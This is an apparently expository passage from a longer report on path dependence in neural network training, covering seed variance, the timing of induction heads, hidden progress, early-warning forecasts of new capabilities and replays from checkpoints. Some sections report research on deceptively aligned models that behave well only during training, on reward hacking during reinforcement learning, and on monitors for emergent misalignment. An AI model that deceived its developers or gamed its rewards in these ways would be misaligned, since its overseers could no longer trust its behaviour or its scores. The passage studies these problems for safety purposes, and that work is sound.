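Models with similar average scores still gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Fully trained models that differed only in random seed had a kappa of about 0.5.

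The researchers also divided each run into phases by fitting a statistical model to summary measures of the weights. In the 160-million-parameter runs, the last three phase changes came at about steps 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with standard deviations across runs of only 800 to 1,600 steps. In the 410-million-parameter runs, the standard deviation was more than 20,000 steps for three of the four changes, even without the two outliers. Because the phases describe the weights rather than abilities, it is unclear whether any ability appeared at such different times.

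The fifty runs are weak evidence about rare or difficult abilities. On four of the eight tasks, models of every size did no better than guessing. Ten seeds are also too few to rule out an ability that appears only occasionally, since one missing from all ten could still have up to a 26% chance of appearing in any given run. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that Madaan and colleagues did ten runs of a much larger model, with seven billion parameters, but the checkpoints are not public.

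### When runs split into two groups

Zhao and colleagues used many more seeds and found skills that only some runs acquired. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. No run did well with fewer than three layers. At three layers, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly, although many runs still failed. The share of successful runs then grew gradually with model size.

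This could also explain jumps across model sizes, because graphs of performance against size usually show one run at each size. If the run at one size fails and the run at the next succeeds, the graph shows a jump even if the chance of success barely changed. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the same task, some seeds produced a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse.

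They also trained models to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds at a time. The training examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order, and the test used sentences where the rules disagree. Always following the grammatical rule scores 100%, and always following word order scores 0%. They added other sentences to the training data, and 90% of these added sentences favoured the grammatical rule. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Scores for three-layer models clustered around 70%, so the smaller models followed neither rule consistently.

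The third experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. To avoid repeating all of pretraining, Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training, again with 80 seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training data, the half-billion-parameter model's runs split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or above. At 5%, nearly all the runs failed, and above 20%, all of them reached about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10% exam questions.

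The failing runs had not learned to answer in the required format, and 25% is only what guessing would score, so the two groups differed mostly in a modest skill. Resetting two layers is also a smaller change than starting from scratch. But the runs' losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who compared runs by training loss would not have seen two groups.

Zhao and colleagues chose tasks where others had already reported jumps or large differences between seeds. Their results show that one run can have a skill that another lacks, but not how common this is. Such differences seem most likely when the model is barely large enough for the skill or the data barely favour it. In the addition and exam experiments, runs succeeded more reliably with a larger model or more relevant data.

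### When the settings determine the timing

Induction heads are a good example of an abrupt change with predictable timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with many different settings and recorded when the heads formed. They could predict the number of training steps, *U*, from the number of passages in each batch, *B*, and the number of tokens in each passage, *C*:

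*U* = e^(13.26) / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

With a batch of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size reduces this by about 23%, although the model reads about 55% more text by then. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed timing, measured in tokens, was 0.986, but the settings varied so widely that even with a correlation this high, the formula could be well off for an individual run.

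The researchers tested the effect of chance by training models with three random seeds in each of six settings. Within each setting, the heads formed at nearly the same time in all three runs. Small differences would have been hard to see, because the researchers saved checkpoints only every 10 million tokens between 10 million and 100 million, and every 100 million after that. Three seeds are also too few to find a rare run in which the heads form very late or never.

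Under this formula, doubling the context length cuts the number of steps by about a third. This seems to conflict with Muşat and colleagues' result that doubling it would quadruple the time until an induction head forms. Aoyama and colleagues, discussing a similar conflict with another study, suggest that a longer passage makes the right earlier token harder to find but also supplies more text per step and more repeated patterns to learn from. On ordinary text, the benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

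The training data determined whether the heads formed at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token had the same next token as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, the heads formed if the next token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 10% or 20% of the time. When it matched only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens recurred.

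The formation of induction heads is therefore not very contingent in the sense of being unpredictable. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models that form them earlier also end up different in other ways, which would make it contingent in the sense of causal dependence.

### High and low path dependence

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger brought these questions into the debate about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, they define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When it is high, what a model learns early varies between runs, persists and shapes the final model. Training with low path dependence produces much the same final model whatever was learned early, and later structures often replace earlier ones.

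Suppose training can give a model an unwanted trait, such as a tendency to deceive its developers. If training is highly path dependent, a test halfway through would be a good guide to whether the finished model will have the trait, and a small early correction could have lasting effects. But a good result in one run would be weak evidence about the next, and two companies using nearly the same method could get different results.

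If path dependence is low, one run would be a good guide to others, but not finding the trait halfway through training could be misleading, because a late reorganisation could introduce it or remove a safeguard that had seemed stable. Early corrections might not last, and a company whose method produced the trait could not expect to get rid of it by retraining with a different random seed.

Hubinger applies the distinction to deceptive alignment in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. It would behave just like a model that had the intended goals, so the outcome depends on which kind training tends to produce. Hubinger argues that if path dependence is high, researchers need to estimate how many steps lead to each kind of model and how much each step improves performance. If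 it is low, they need to know which kind is simpler.

Hubinger cited McCoy's BERT models as evidence for high path dependence, along with reinforcement learning, where one run of a setup can succeed and another learn almost nothing. He cited grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the networks eventually reach the exact rule whatever they learned first. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent produces particular solutions about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible. Grokking is weak support for a general claim, because an arithmetic table has one correct rule, whereas the BERT models disagreed where the training data fit more than one rule.

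A single scale from low to high may also be too simple. Hebbar and Hubinger ask separately how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one and how well another run predicts it. They leave open whether good prediction from one means poor prediction from the other. Zion's bacteria suggest that it need not, since their mutations were repeatable and also seemed to depend on earlier mutations.

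The PolyPythias runs allow a rough comparison for language models. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 7% of training, a model's answers agreed with its own final answers about as closely as finished models with different seeds agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.5 in both cases. This hints that the early path mattered little, but the comparison favours the finished models, which agree partly because they are more often right.

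An outcome can also be the same across seeds and still be easy to change. Aoyama and colleagues found that the seed had almost no effect on when induction heads formed, but by their formula, raising the batch size from 4 to 512 would make the heads form in about a sixth as many steps. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested treating path dependence as a property of each training process, which developers might be able to choose.

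The evidence fits this view better than a single answer for all of AI training. Runs of the same setup usually differ little in average performance, by about one percentage point in McCoy's experiment. The timing of a common mechanism can be nearly as consistent, although the larger Pythia models are a reason for caution. Mechanisms vary more where several rules fit the training data. A skill near the limit of what the model and data support can be fully present in one run and absent in another. A dangerous capability is therefore most likely to differ between runs when models first become able to learn it, which is also when developers have the least experience with it.

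## Hidden preparation and forecasts built on it

If a capability appears late, or in only one of several similar runs, something may have changed in the successful run beforehand. In the LTEE, a mutation that helped the bacteria feed on acetate arose long before anyone observed the citrate trait, and it made that trait more likely to evolve. Researchers have found hidden preparation in neural networks too, but the term covers three different things, only one of which biologists call potentiation.

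### A component, a hidden capability or a head start

Before a capability appears, a network may already contain a component that the capability will use. An induction head, for example, depends on another head that attends to the previous token, and that head can form before the network can continue a repeated pattern. Researchers find such components by examining the network's internal activity, and test their importance by removing or transplanting them.

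Alternatively, the network may already have the capability, but ordinary prompts do not bring it out. Researchers can show this by finding a better prompt or by changing the network's internal activity, without further training.

Finally, the network may lack the capability but be likely to gain it with further training. This is potentiation, the rise in *P*(*t*) that replay experiments measure.

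A component can form in a network that will never gain the capability, because the remaining components would not help it fit the training data. Even before a network contains any recognisable component, it can be more likely than others to gain the capability. Examining a single checkpoint can therefore reveal components and hidden capabilities, but it gives only indirect evidence of potentiation.

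Dahiya and Blondin show that parts of one mechanism can develop at different rates. They studied the period early in training when Pythia models prefer the wrong name at the end of a sentence. In the finished models, one attention head helps by suppressing the repeated name. When the 160-million-parameter model was performing worst on this task, the head gave that name less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early checkpoint of three model sizes produced 35% to 68% of the models' eventual improvement in preferring the right name. Much of the early network could therefore already use the mature head before training had produced it. The transplant does not show how likely training was to produce that head.

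### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task that gives no credit for a partly correct guess. In one version, each example is a string of 50 random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. The network has to find the right three bits among 19,600 possible sets, and a guess that gets two of the three right predicts the label no better than a coin toss. For most of the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then quickly fell to zero.

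Training makes progress before the error falls, even though it looks like a blind search that ends with a lucky hit. In a blind search, the first few tries are as likely to succeed as any others, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended heavily on the random starting weights and much less on which training examples followed. Barak and colleagues proved that, for certain simple networks, the gradient already contains a weak signal about the right bits at the first step. Training amplifies this signal long before it affects the error.

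They tracked the amplification with a progress measure, a number that improves steadily before the visible jump. Theirs was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

ρ(*t*) = maxᵢ |*w*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(0)|

This number grew throughout the flat period, and its course looked different when they trained a network on random labels.

Training from the same starting weights on different data is also a small replay experiment, with time to success as the outcome. It shows that some networks had a head start before training began. The flat periods in Baherwani's small transformers suggest that the pattern is not limited to Barak's simple networks.

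Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network builds before grokking becomes visible. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, and showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The finished network treats numbers as angles. To add *a* and *b*, it scores each possible answer *c* by combining terms of the form

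cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for five different values of *k*. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For a wrong answer, the terms are smaller and tend to cancel out.

Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two progress measures. Restricted loss measures how well the general method works by itself, and is calculated by keeping only the five useful frequencies in the network's output. Excluded loss is calculated on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and measures how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

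The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was therefore building the general method for about 8,000 passes before its performance on unseen sums jumped. That jump came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the memorised answers.

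*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases in networks that learned other mathematical operations, so the result is not limited to addition. But Nanda and colleagues could identify the five frequencies to track only from the finished network, and they say their measures could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### A capability that ordinary prompts miss

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, while others failed.

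The researchers also tried two less ordinary methods on the saved checkpoints. They either exaggerated the colour in the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than any real example had, or added the internal activity that corresponds to blue directly to the network. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

Neither method worked on earlier checkpoints, and both began to work at about the same step whatever the seed, which suggests that the researchers were not supplying the missing ability themselves. Park and colleagues also took the part of a successful final network that reads the prompt and put it into checkpoints from earlier in training. Checkpoints from about the same step onward could then draw the right images. So by step 6,000, the networks could already draw small blue circles, and they mostly still had to learn to connect the prompt to that ability.

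A more realistic test used photographs of celebrities, with no women in hats in the training data. Ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat failed throughout two million training steps, but changing the model's internal activity produced such pictures from about step 500,000.

Under ordinary prompts, only some of Park's five runs seemed to have a capability, but all five had it. Some of the differences between language model runs with different seeds may also come from elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do. This is less likely in Zhao's addition experiment, because the models trained directly on the format of the test.

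A hidden capability is an early sign of what users will later see, but it can itself appear without warning. Park and colleagues contrast their result with grokking because the internal change in their networks was sudden too. Their evidence comes from image generators, mostly with very simple pictures, so their suggestion that generative models in general work this way is still a hypothesis.

Rare harmful answers from language models pose a related problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Jones and colleagues take a small sample of prompts and look at those most likely to produce the harmful answer. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the sample grows, so the researchers can estimate the risk for up to a thousand times as many prompts. The method forecasts how often an existing model will misbehave, but it doesn't predict what further training will add.

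### Changes in the shape of the loss

Nanda's progress measures require a known mechanism. The local learning coefficient does not, which makes it attractive for monitoring capabilities that nobody understands yet. Suppose a network's weights are at a low point of the loss, and consider all the nearby settings with a loss no more than ε higher. The volume *V* of those settings shrinks as ε does, roughly as

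*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Take a network with two weights, *u* and *v*. If its loss is *u*² + *v*², any change to either weight makes it worse, and λ is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other, and λ is only ½. *Patterning* (2026) treats λ as a measure of how complex a network's solution is. To estimate it, researchers repeatedly nudge the weights around a checkpoint and record how much the loss rises.

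Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ in a language model with three million parameters. They used the flat points in the λ curve to divide training into five stages, and four of them matched changes they could recognise. The model learned common pairs of tokens by step 900 and common longer phrases by step 6,500. Heads that attend to the previous token then developed until step 8,500, and induction heads until step 17,000.

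The heads that would later continue repeated patterns began to connect before step 6,500, when neither the model's output nor its attention patterns showed any sign of the mechanism. But Hoogland and colleagues found this early connection by separately measuring particular heads, which they had chosen because of their later role. The curve for λ showed when the model was changing but not what it was about to learn. And because λ fell during one of the stages that led to induction heads, a developer could not simply watch for it to rise.

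Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the approach on a much larger model. They first intervened on the 144 components in Pythia-1B to determine which ones help it match brackets. They then compared each component's importance with the shape of the loss around its weights at every public checkpoint.

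Changes in importance correlated with changes in how steeply the loss rose (median rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence about any particular component. A measure closer to λ was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of components already in the bracket mechanism. Ji and colleagues also found that, at this scale, the usual estimation method moves the weights so far that the model's predictions change. For now, λ is better for finding stages in a completed run than for predicting a named capability.

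### From a sign to a forecast

Most of these studies are a weak source of warnings because researchers find a mechanism in a trained model and then look for its beginnings in the checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. Someone monitoring a run in progress does not know which change to look for, or whether a given change will lead to anything.

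Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, proposes a way to score warnings. The event is the first time a model passes a fixed level on a test, and the forecaster can raise one alarm per run. The lead time is

lead = *t*(event) − *t*(alarm)

and a false alarm is an alarm in a run where the capability never appears. A forecaster needs a good result on both, since an alarm at step one of every run would have an excellent lead time and be useless.

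How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by Biderman and colleagues on predicting whether a model will memorise a particular text. They argued for catching as many cases as possible, because a missed case means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute.

Some signals give almost no lead time. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on a much wider range of tasks. The monitor predicted the rate of bad behaviour and raised an alarm when the prediction passed 6%. In the 24 runs where both the predicted and actual rates passed 6%, the alarm came before the actual rate passed 6% in 4 runs, at the same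 step in 16 and afterwards in 4, so the median lead was zero steps. Such an alarm could still be useful for stopping a run promptly, but it detects misalignment rather than forecasting it.

Other signals have not had this kind of test. Howe discusses a 2026 paper by Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer, *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, which proposes spectral warning signs. These are computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that summarises its structure. Hennick and Corlouer borrow their signal from physics and call it a heat capacity, after the quantity that often peaks when a material changes phase. They studied it in four settings where networks change abruptly. According to Howe, they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates, or compare the signal with simpler ones.

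Howe's experience with a different spectral signal is a reason to want those numbers. In experiments on grokking, that signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But in a follow-up test with criteria fixed in advance, it raised false alarms in new runs that could not grok, and it turned out to be responding mostly to a change Howe had made to the training. A spectral signal can therefore seem to give early warning and still be unreliable, though this does not show that Hennick and Corlouer's signal would fail.

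### Forecasts from weaker models and smaller runs

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took a different approach that needs no knowledge of a model's internal workings. They wanted to predict when a series of models would start to do better than chance on a task, using only models that could not yet do so. They fine-tuned these models on the task to see how close they were to that point.

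They described accuracy on a task as flat until the pretraining loss *L* falls to some value *E*, and rising in a straight line after that:

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Fine-tuning moved the turning point *E* towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. With *D* examples, the turning point followed

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

The researchers estimated *k*, α and *C* from the fine-tuned models, then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The extended curve forecasts where a model without fine-tuning will begin to succeed.

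Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with three billion parameters and tested the forecasts on models with seven and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 of the true one on the loss scale. They then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early the method worked. On a general knowledge exam and a set of maths problems, it could predict a turning point that took about four times as much training computation as the last remaining checkpoint, but only about twice as much on tests of common sense and grammar.

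An error of 0.1 in loss may correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast, Snell and colleagues predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve difficult programming problems at a loss about 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained such a model on the same data, so the forecast remains untested.

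The method also does not show whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a capability that is already there, and Snell and colleagues leave the question open. If fine-tuning speeds up a change, it is close to a replay under favourable conditions, like the Idaho experiments that selected directly for growth on citrate. If it only brings out an existing capability, the forecast is about when ordinary prompts will reveal that capability. The second case is more urgent for a developer worried about misuse, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can use the capability now.

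Smaller runs can also support forecasts about reinforcement learning. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They defined its onset as the first step at which at least half the model's attempts were hacks. Models that already hacked often did not always reach this point sooner than others. The onset also depended on the order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs of the same setup.

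Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks how the chance of hacking changes on each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to forecast eight new setups for a model with 4 billion. Its median forecast was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of each new setup. This is good evidence that runs of a small model can predict when hacking will appear in a larger one, at least for known loopholes in the same set of programming problems. The simulator needs a reliable way to detect hacking and reference runs in which it has already happened.

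### Thirty transformers and one precursor

Howe's main experiment is the clearest test so far of whether a component inside the network can provide advance warning of a new capability. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. The capability was continuing repeated patterns, which induction heads do, and the precursor was the head that attends to the previous token. Howe set the warning to trigger when the first layer's score for previous-token attention reached 0.10, and counted the capability as having appeared when the model's advantage at predicting repeated text reached 2 on the loss scale at two evaluations in a row.

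The capability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 across the 30 runs. Aoyama's formula for induction heads uses only the training settings, so it would give the same answer for every run, but the precursor distinguished between them. The order of the alarms matched the order of the events with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point.

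| Signal | Rank correlation with onset | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Best threshold on the training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss rule had the same correlation even though it gave almost no notice, because it detected the change as it happened. In at least one run, its alarm came after the event. Howe had also chosen the rule's threshold with hindsight, to give it the best chance. Early, weak signs of copying in the model's behaviour did not help predict the timing, with a correlation of −0.03.

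The lead was also consistent, ranging from 825 to 1,125 steps. Guessing the midpoint between the earliest and latest successes could be wrong by up to 875 steps, while a forecast of 975 steps after the alarm was never wrong by more than 150. Howe calibrated a forecast interval 300 steps wide on half the runs, and it contained the event in all 15 of the others.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 more networks that could not gain the capability. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the mechanism. None triggered a false alarm, but with 15 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%.

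Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs. It was right in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. But when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the lead more than doubled, so a fixed number of steps would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 84%. This suggests a better rule:

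*t*(event) ≈ 1.19 × *t*(alarm)

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm. An alarm at step 5,000 would forecast the capability between steps 5,550 and 6,800. Howe found this rule after seeing the data, then tested it on five runs with a new learning rate, and the interval contained all five events. Five runs are too few to establish how reliable it is, and nobody knows why the fraction is about 84%.

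The order of events also seems to hold in models that Howe did not train. In public checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, the previous-token head formed before the capability appeared. After a billion tokens, for example, an OLMo 2 model had the head but no advantage on repeated text. Howe could not use these checkpoints to test the forecasts for individual seeds, because they come from collections with only one run of each setup.

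### When the precursor has another use

In the first artificial language, the current token was enough to predict the next one unless the text repeated itself. A head that attends to the previous token was therefore useful only for repetition, and it did not form in runs without repeated text. This made false alarms unlikely, so Howe designed a second language to break the rule. In that language, the next token also depended on the token before the current one, which made the head useful for ordinary prediction.

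Howe trained ten networks that could not gain the capability in this language. The precursor appeared in all ten, and the rule raised ten false alarms, some as early as step 650. The component was real, but training never had any chance of producing the capability. A component can therefore be necessary for a capability without indicating whether the capability will follow.

Biologists watching for the citrate trait could have made the same mistake with *gltA*, since another LTEE population also has a lasting mutation in that gene but has never evolved the trait.

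Howe fixed the problem by raising the alarm only when the precursor and an early behavioural signal, a slight advantage on repeated text, were present at the same evaluation. The behavioural signal alone gave temporary false alarms in two of ten runs, but the combination gave none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the capability appeared, the combined alarm perfectly predicted the order in which the runs gained it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the combination before running the test, so it was not chosen to fit the result.

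Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. That figure applies only to the kinds of blocked runs that Howe built. The results from the second language show how much the rate can change when the training data give a component another use, which probably happens often in the varied text that large models learn from.

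In Howe's grokking experiments, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on one set of runs. When Howe changed the training so that the overall size of the weights no longer tracked progress, the warning time collapsed. The change disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down. A developer who changes the training method would therefore need to test the forecaster again.

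### What a forecast requires

Forecasts like Howe's require a named capability, a test that shows when it has appeared, and a known precursor. Researchers knew what to look for before induction heads formed because they had already analyzed the finished mechanism in other models. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor, and nobody can trace a mechanism back from a capability that no model has yet shown. A precursor found in one model might help forecast the capability in the next, if it develops the same way in both.

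The third requirement is a set of runs in which the capability cannot form, including some in which the precursor is useful for something else. Without them, a developer cannot distinguish a warning of the capability from a sign of ordinary learning. Such runs take little compute for a two-layer transformer, and Howe did all the experiments on one consumer graphics card. A leading developer usually has a single full-sized run and nothing to compare it with.

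Smaller blocked runs may be feasible for some dangerous capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes *Deep Ignorance*, a project by O'Brien and colleagues that removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The project aimed to make models safer, but checkpoints from such runs could also show whether a proposed precursor of that knowledge appears without it. Measuring how far the precursor precedes the knowledge would require matching runs with the hazardous text left in.

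## Replaying training from checkpoints

A developer who finds a new capability in a single full-sized model cannot tell whether training was bound to produce it or produced it by chance. Restarting the run from its checkpoints gives the developer other runs to compare with the original. Blount, Borland and Lenski similarly restarted evolution from frozen samples of bacteria and showed that the ability to grow on citrate had become more likely to evolve over time.

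### The procedure

The researcher chooses an outcome with a clear cutoff, such as solving at least half the problems on a test at two evaluations in a row. They take several checkpoints from a run that reached it and restart several copies from each, with the same settings but a new random order for the remaining data. After training the copies further, they plot the share of each checkpoint's copies that reached the outcome against the checkpoint's position in the original run. This share estimates *P*(*t*), so a rise in the plot is potentiation, and the steepest part is the place to look for a cause.

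The original run should not count as one of the reruns, because the researcher picked it for its success. Training one extra copy with the original data order is still worthwhile. If that copy does not gain the capability at about the same step as the original run did, the restart has changed the training, and the other results will be hard to interpret.

Ferguson and Lalejini recommend replays mainly for rare outcomes. If every run reaches the outcome, the success rate is already near 100% at the first checkpoint and can barely rise at later ones. In language models, the best candidates are therefore skills that are learned in only some runs when the random seed varies.

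### Choices that can spoil a replay

It is easy to lose the optimizer state when restarting from a checkpoint. For each weight, AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. In the middle of training, a weight's gradient often changes sign from step to step, so this ratio is usually well below 1 in magnitude. If the researcher loads only the weights, both averages restart from zero. AdamW corrects for this, which makes the ratio on the next step *g*/√(*g*²), or 1 or −1. Nearly every weight then moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. These large updates could delay a capability or destroy a fragile precursor to it. The reset matters less if every copy gets it and the researcher compares the copies only with each other.

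The learning-rate schedule can create a false trend. Many runs lower the learning rate along half a cosine wave. If *x* is the fraction of training completed, and ignoring the warm-up and any minimum rate,

η(*x*) = ½ η_max (1 + cos π*x*)

The learning rate is 98% of its peak at the 10% checkpoint and 2% of its peak at the 90% checkpoint. A short branch from the later checkpoint can hardly change the model, so a low success rate there may be weak evidence of how ready the model was. Raising the learning rate back to its peak lets every branch change the model equally, but it can also undo the gains from late training at a low rate. Runs with a constant learning rate, such as the SwaFlow models, avoid this problem.

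The researcher also has to decide what to randomise. All copies start with the checkpoint's weights, but the data order and any dropout can vary, as can the model's sampled answers in reinforcement learning. If the copies train to the end, reshuffling changes only the order of the remaining documents. In a short branch it also changes which documents are included, and a rare but important one may be missing from most branches. A new order should still keep the stages of the original run. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), presenting data in planned stages can stabilise early training and reduce the differences between seeds, so mixing the stages would add a systematic change to the random ones.

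As with bacteria, the length of the reruns affects what they measure. A branch that lasts 5% of training measures the chance that the capability appears within that time. All such branches from a checkpoint could fail even if every full rerun from it would succeed. Recording when each copy succeeds is also useful, because even if they all succeed, some may take longer than others.

Finally, the researcher has to count reruns correctly. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, notes that a job that stops and resumes is still one run, however many segments the logs contain. Test questions don't count as extra runs either, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studied models that had learned reward hacking, warns that error bars based on evaluation samples can understate the variation between training runs. When the study gave each run a single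 score, it had only four or five runs per condition, so the p-value could not go below 0.008 however large the difference. With five runs per condition, there are 252 ways to assign the ten scores to the two conditions, and only two of them put the five highest scores in the same condition (2/252 ≈ 0.008).

### What twenty reruns per checkpoint can show

Suppose a researcher restarts 20 copies from each of five checkpoints. Two copies from the 30% checkpoint gain the capability, as do nine from the 50% checkpoint. The estimates of *P* are 10% and 45%, and Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03 for the difference.

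That is reasonable evidence if the researcher planned to compare those two checkpoints. It is weaker, as with the smallest of Ferguson's jumps, if the researcher picked the largest of the four differences between neighbouring checkpoints. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, so the later checkpoint would need 11 successes instead of nine. A single test for a trend across all 100 reruns would usually be a better way to tell whether *P* rose at all, though it would not show where.

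Small replays also miss real changes. If *P* rose from 10% to 45% between two checkpoints, 20 reruns from each checkpoint would reach p < 0.05 only about 62% of the time. If none of the 20 reruns from a checkpoint succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The next checkpoint would then need at least five successes in 20 for the difference to reach p < 0.05.

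Low probabilities are much harder to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, a developer would need roughly 300 reruns per checkpoint. The developer might care a lot about a 5% chance of a dangerous capability, but could not distinguish it from a 1% chance with an affordable number of reruns.

The compute required depends mostly on how long the reruns last. The table gives it in units of one complete training run, assuming that every step uses the same amount.

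| Starting checkpoint | 20 reruns to the end | 20 branches lasting 5% of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 1 |
| 30% | 14 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 |
| 70% | 6 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 5 |

If a complete run costs $200 million, the full reruns cost $10 billion and the short branches $1 billion. Reruns from the earliest checkpoint account for more than a third of the $10 billion, although they will often produce the fewest successes. The researcher can save money by stopping each copy once it reaches the outcome, or by testing widely spaced checkpoints first, as in the Avida replays. Even so, full replays of pretraining are realistic only for models far smaller than the leading ones.

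### When copies stop diverging

Researchers have branched training from checkpoints for years, though usually to study the weights rather than a capability. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for *k* steps, made two copies and finished training them with different data orders and random changes to the images. They then asked whether the two finished networks, with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, lay in the same region of low error. To find out, they blended the weights in different proportions α and measured the error *E* of each blend:

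barrier = max over α of *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂)]

If the barrier is near zero, the copies ended up in the same region. When Frankle and colleagues split the copies at the very start, the blends of all but the smallest network did no better than random guessing. Copies that split later ended up in the same region, starting from 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% for ResNet-50, which learned a much larger set of images.

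Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two networks, giving every copy a full-length run and restarting the learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the originals. Any replay that trains copies only for the remaining time could use this control.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) used the same branching method alongside several other measurements. In its image classifiers, the first two or three passes through the training data determined which region the network ended up in. How the network responded to training also changed rapidly during this period and more steadily afterwards.

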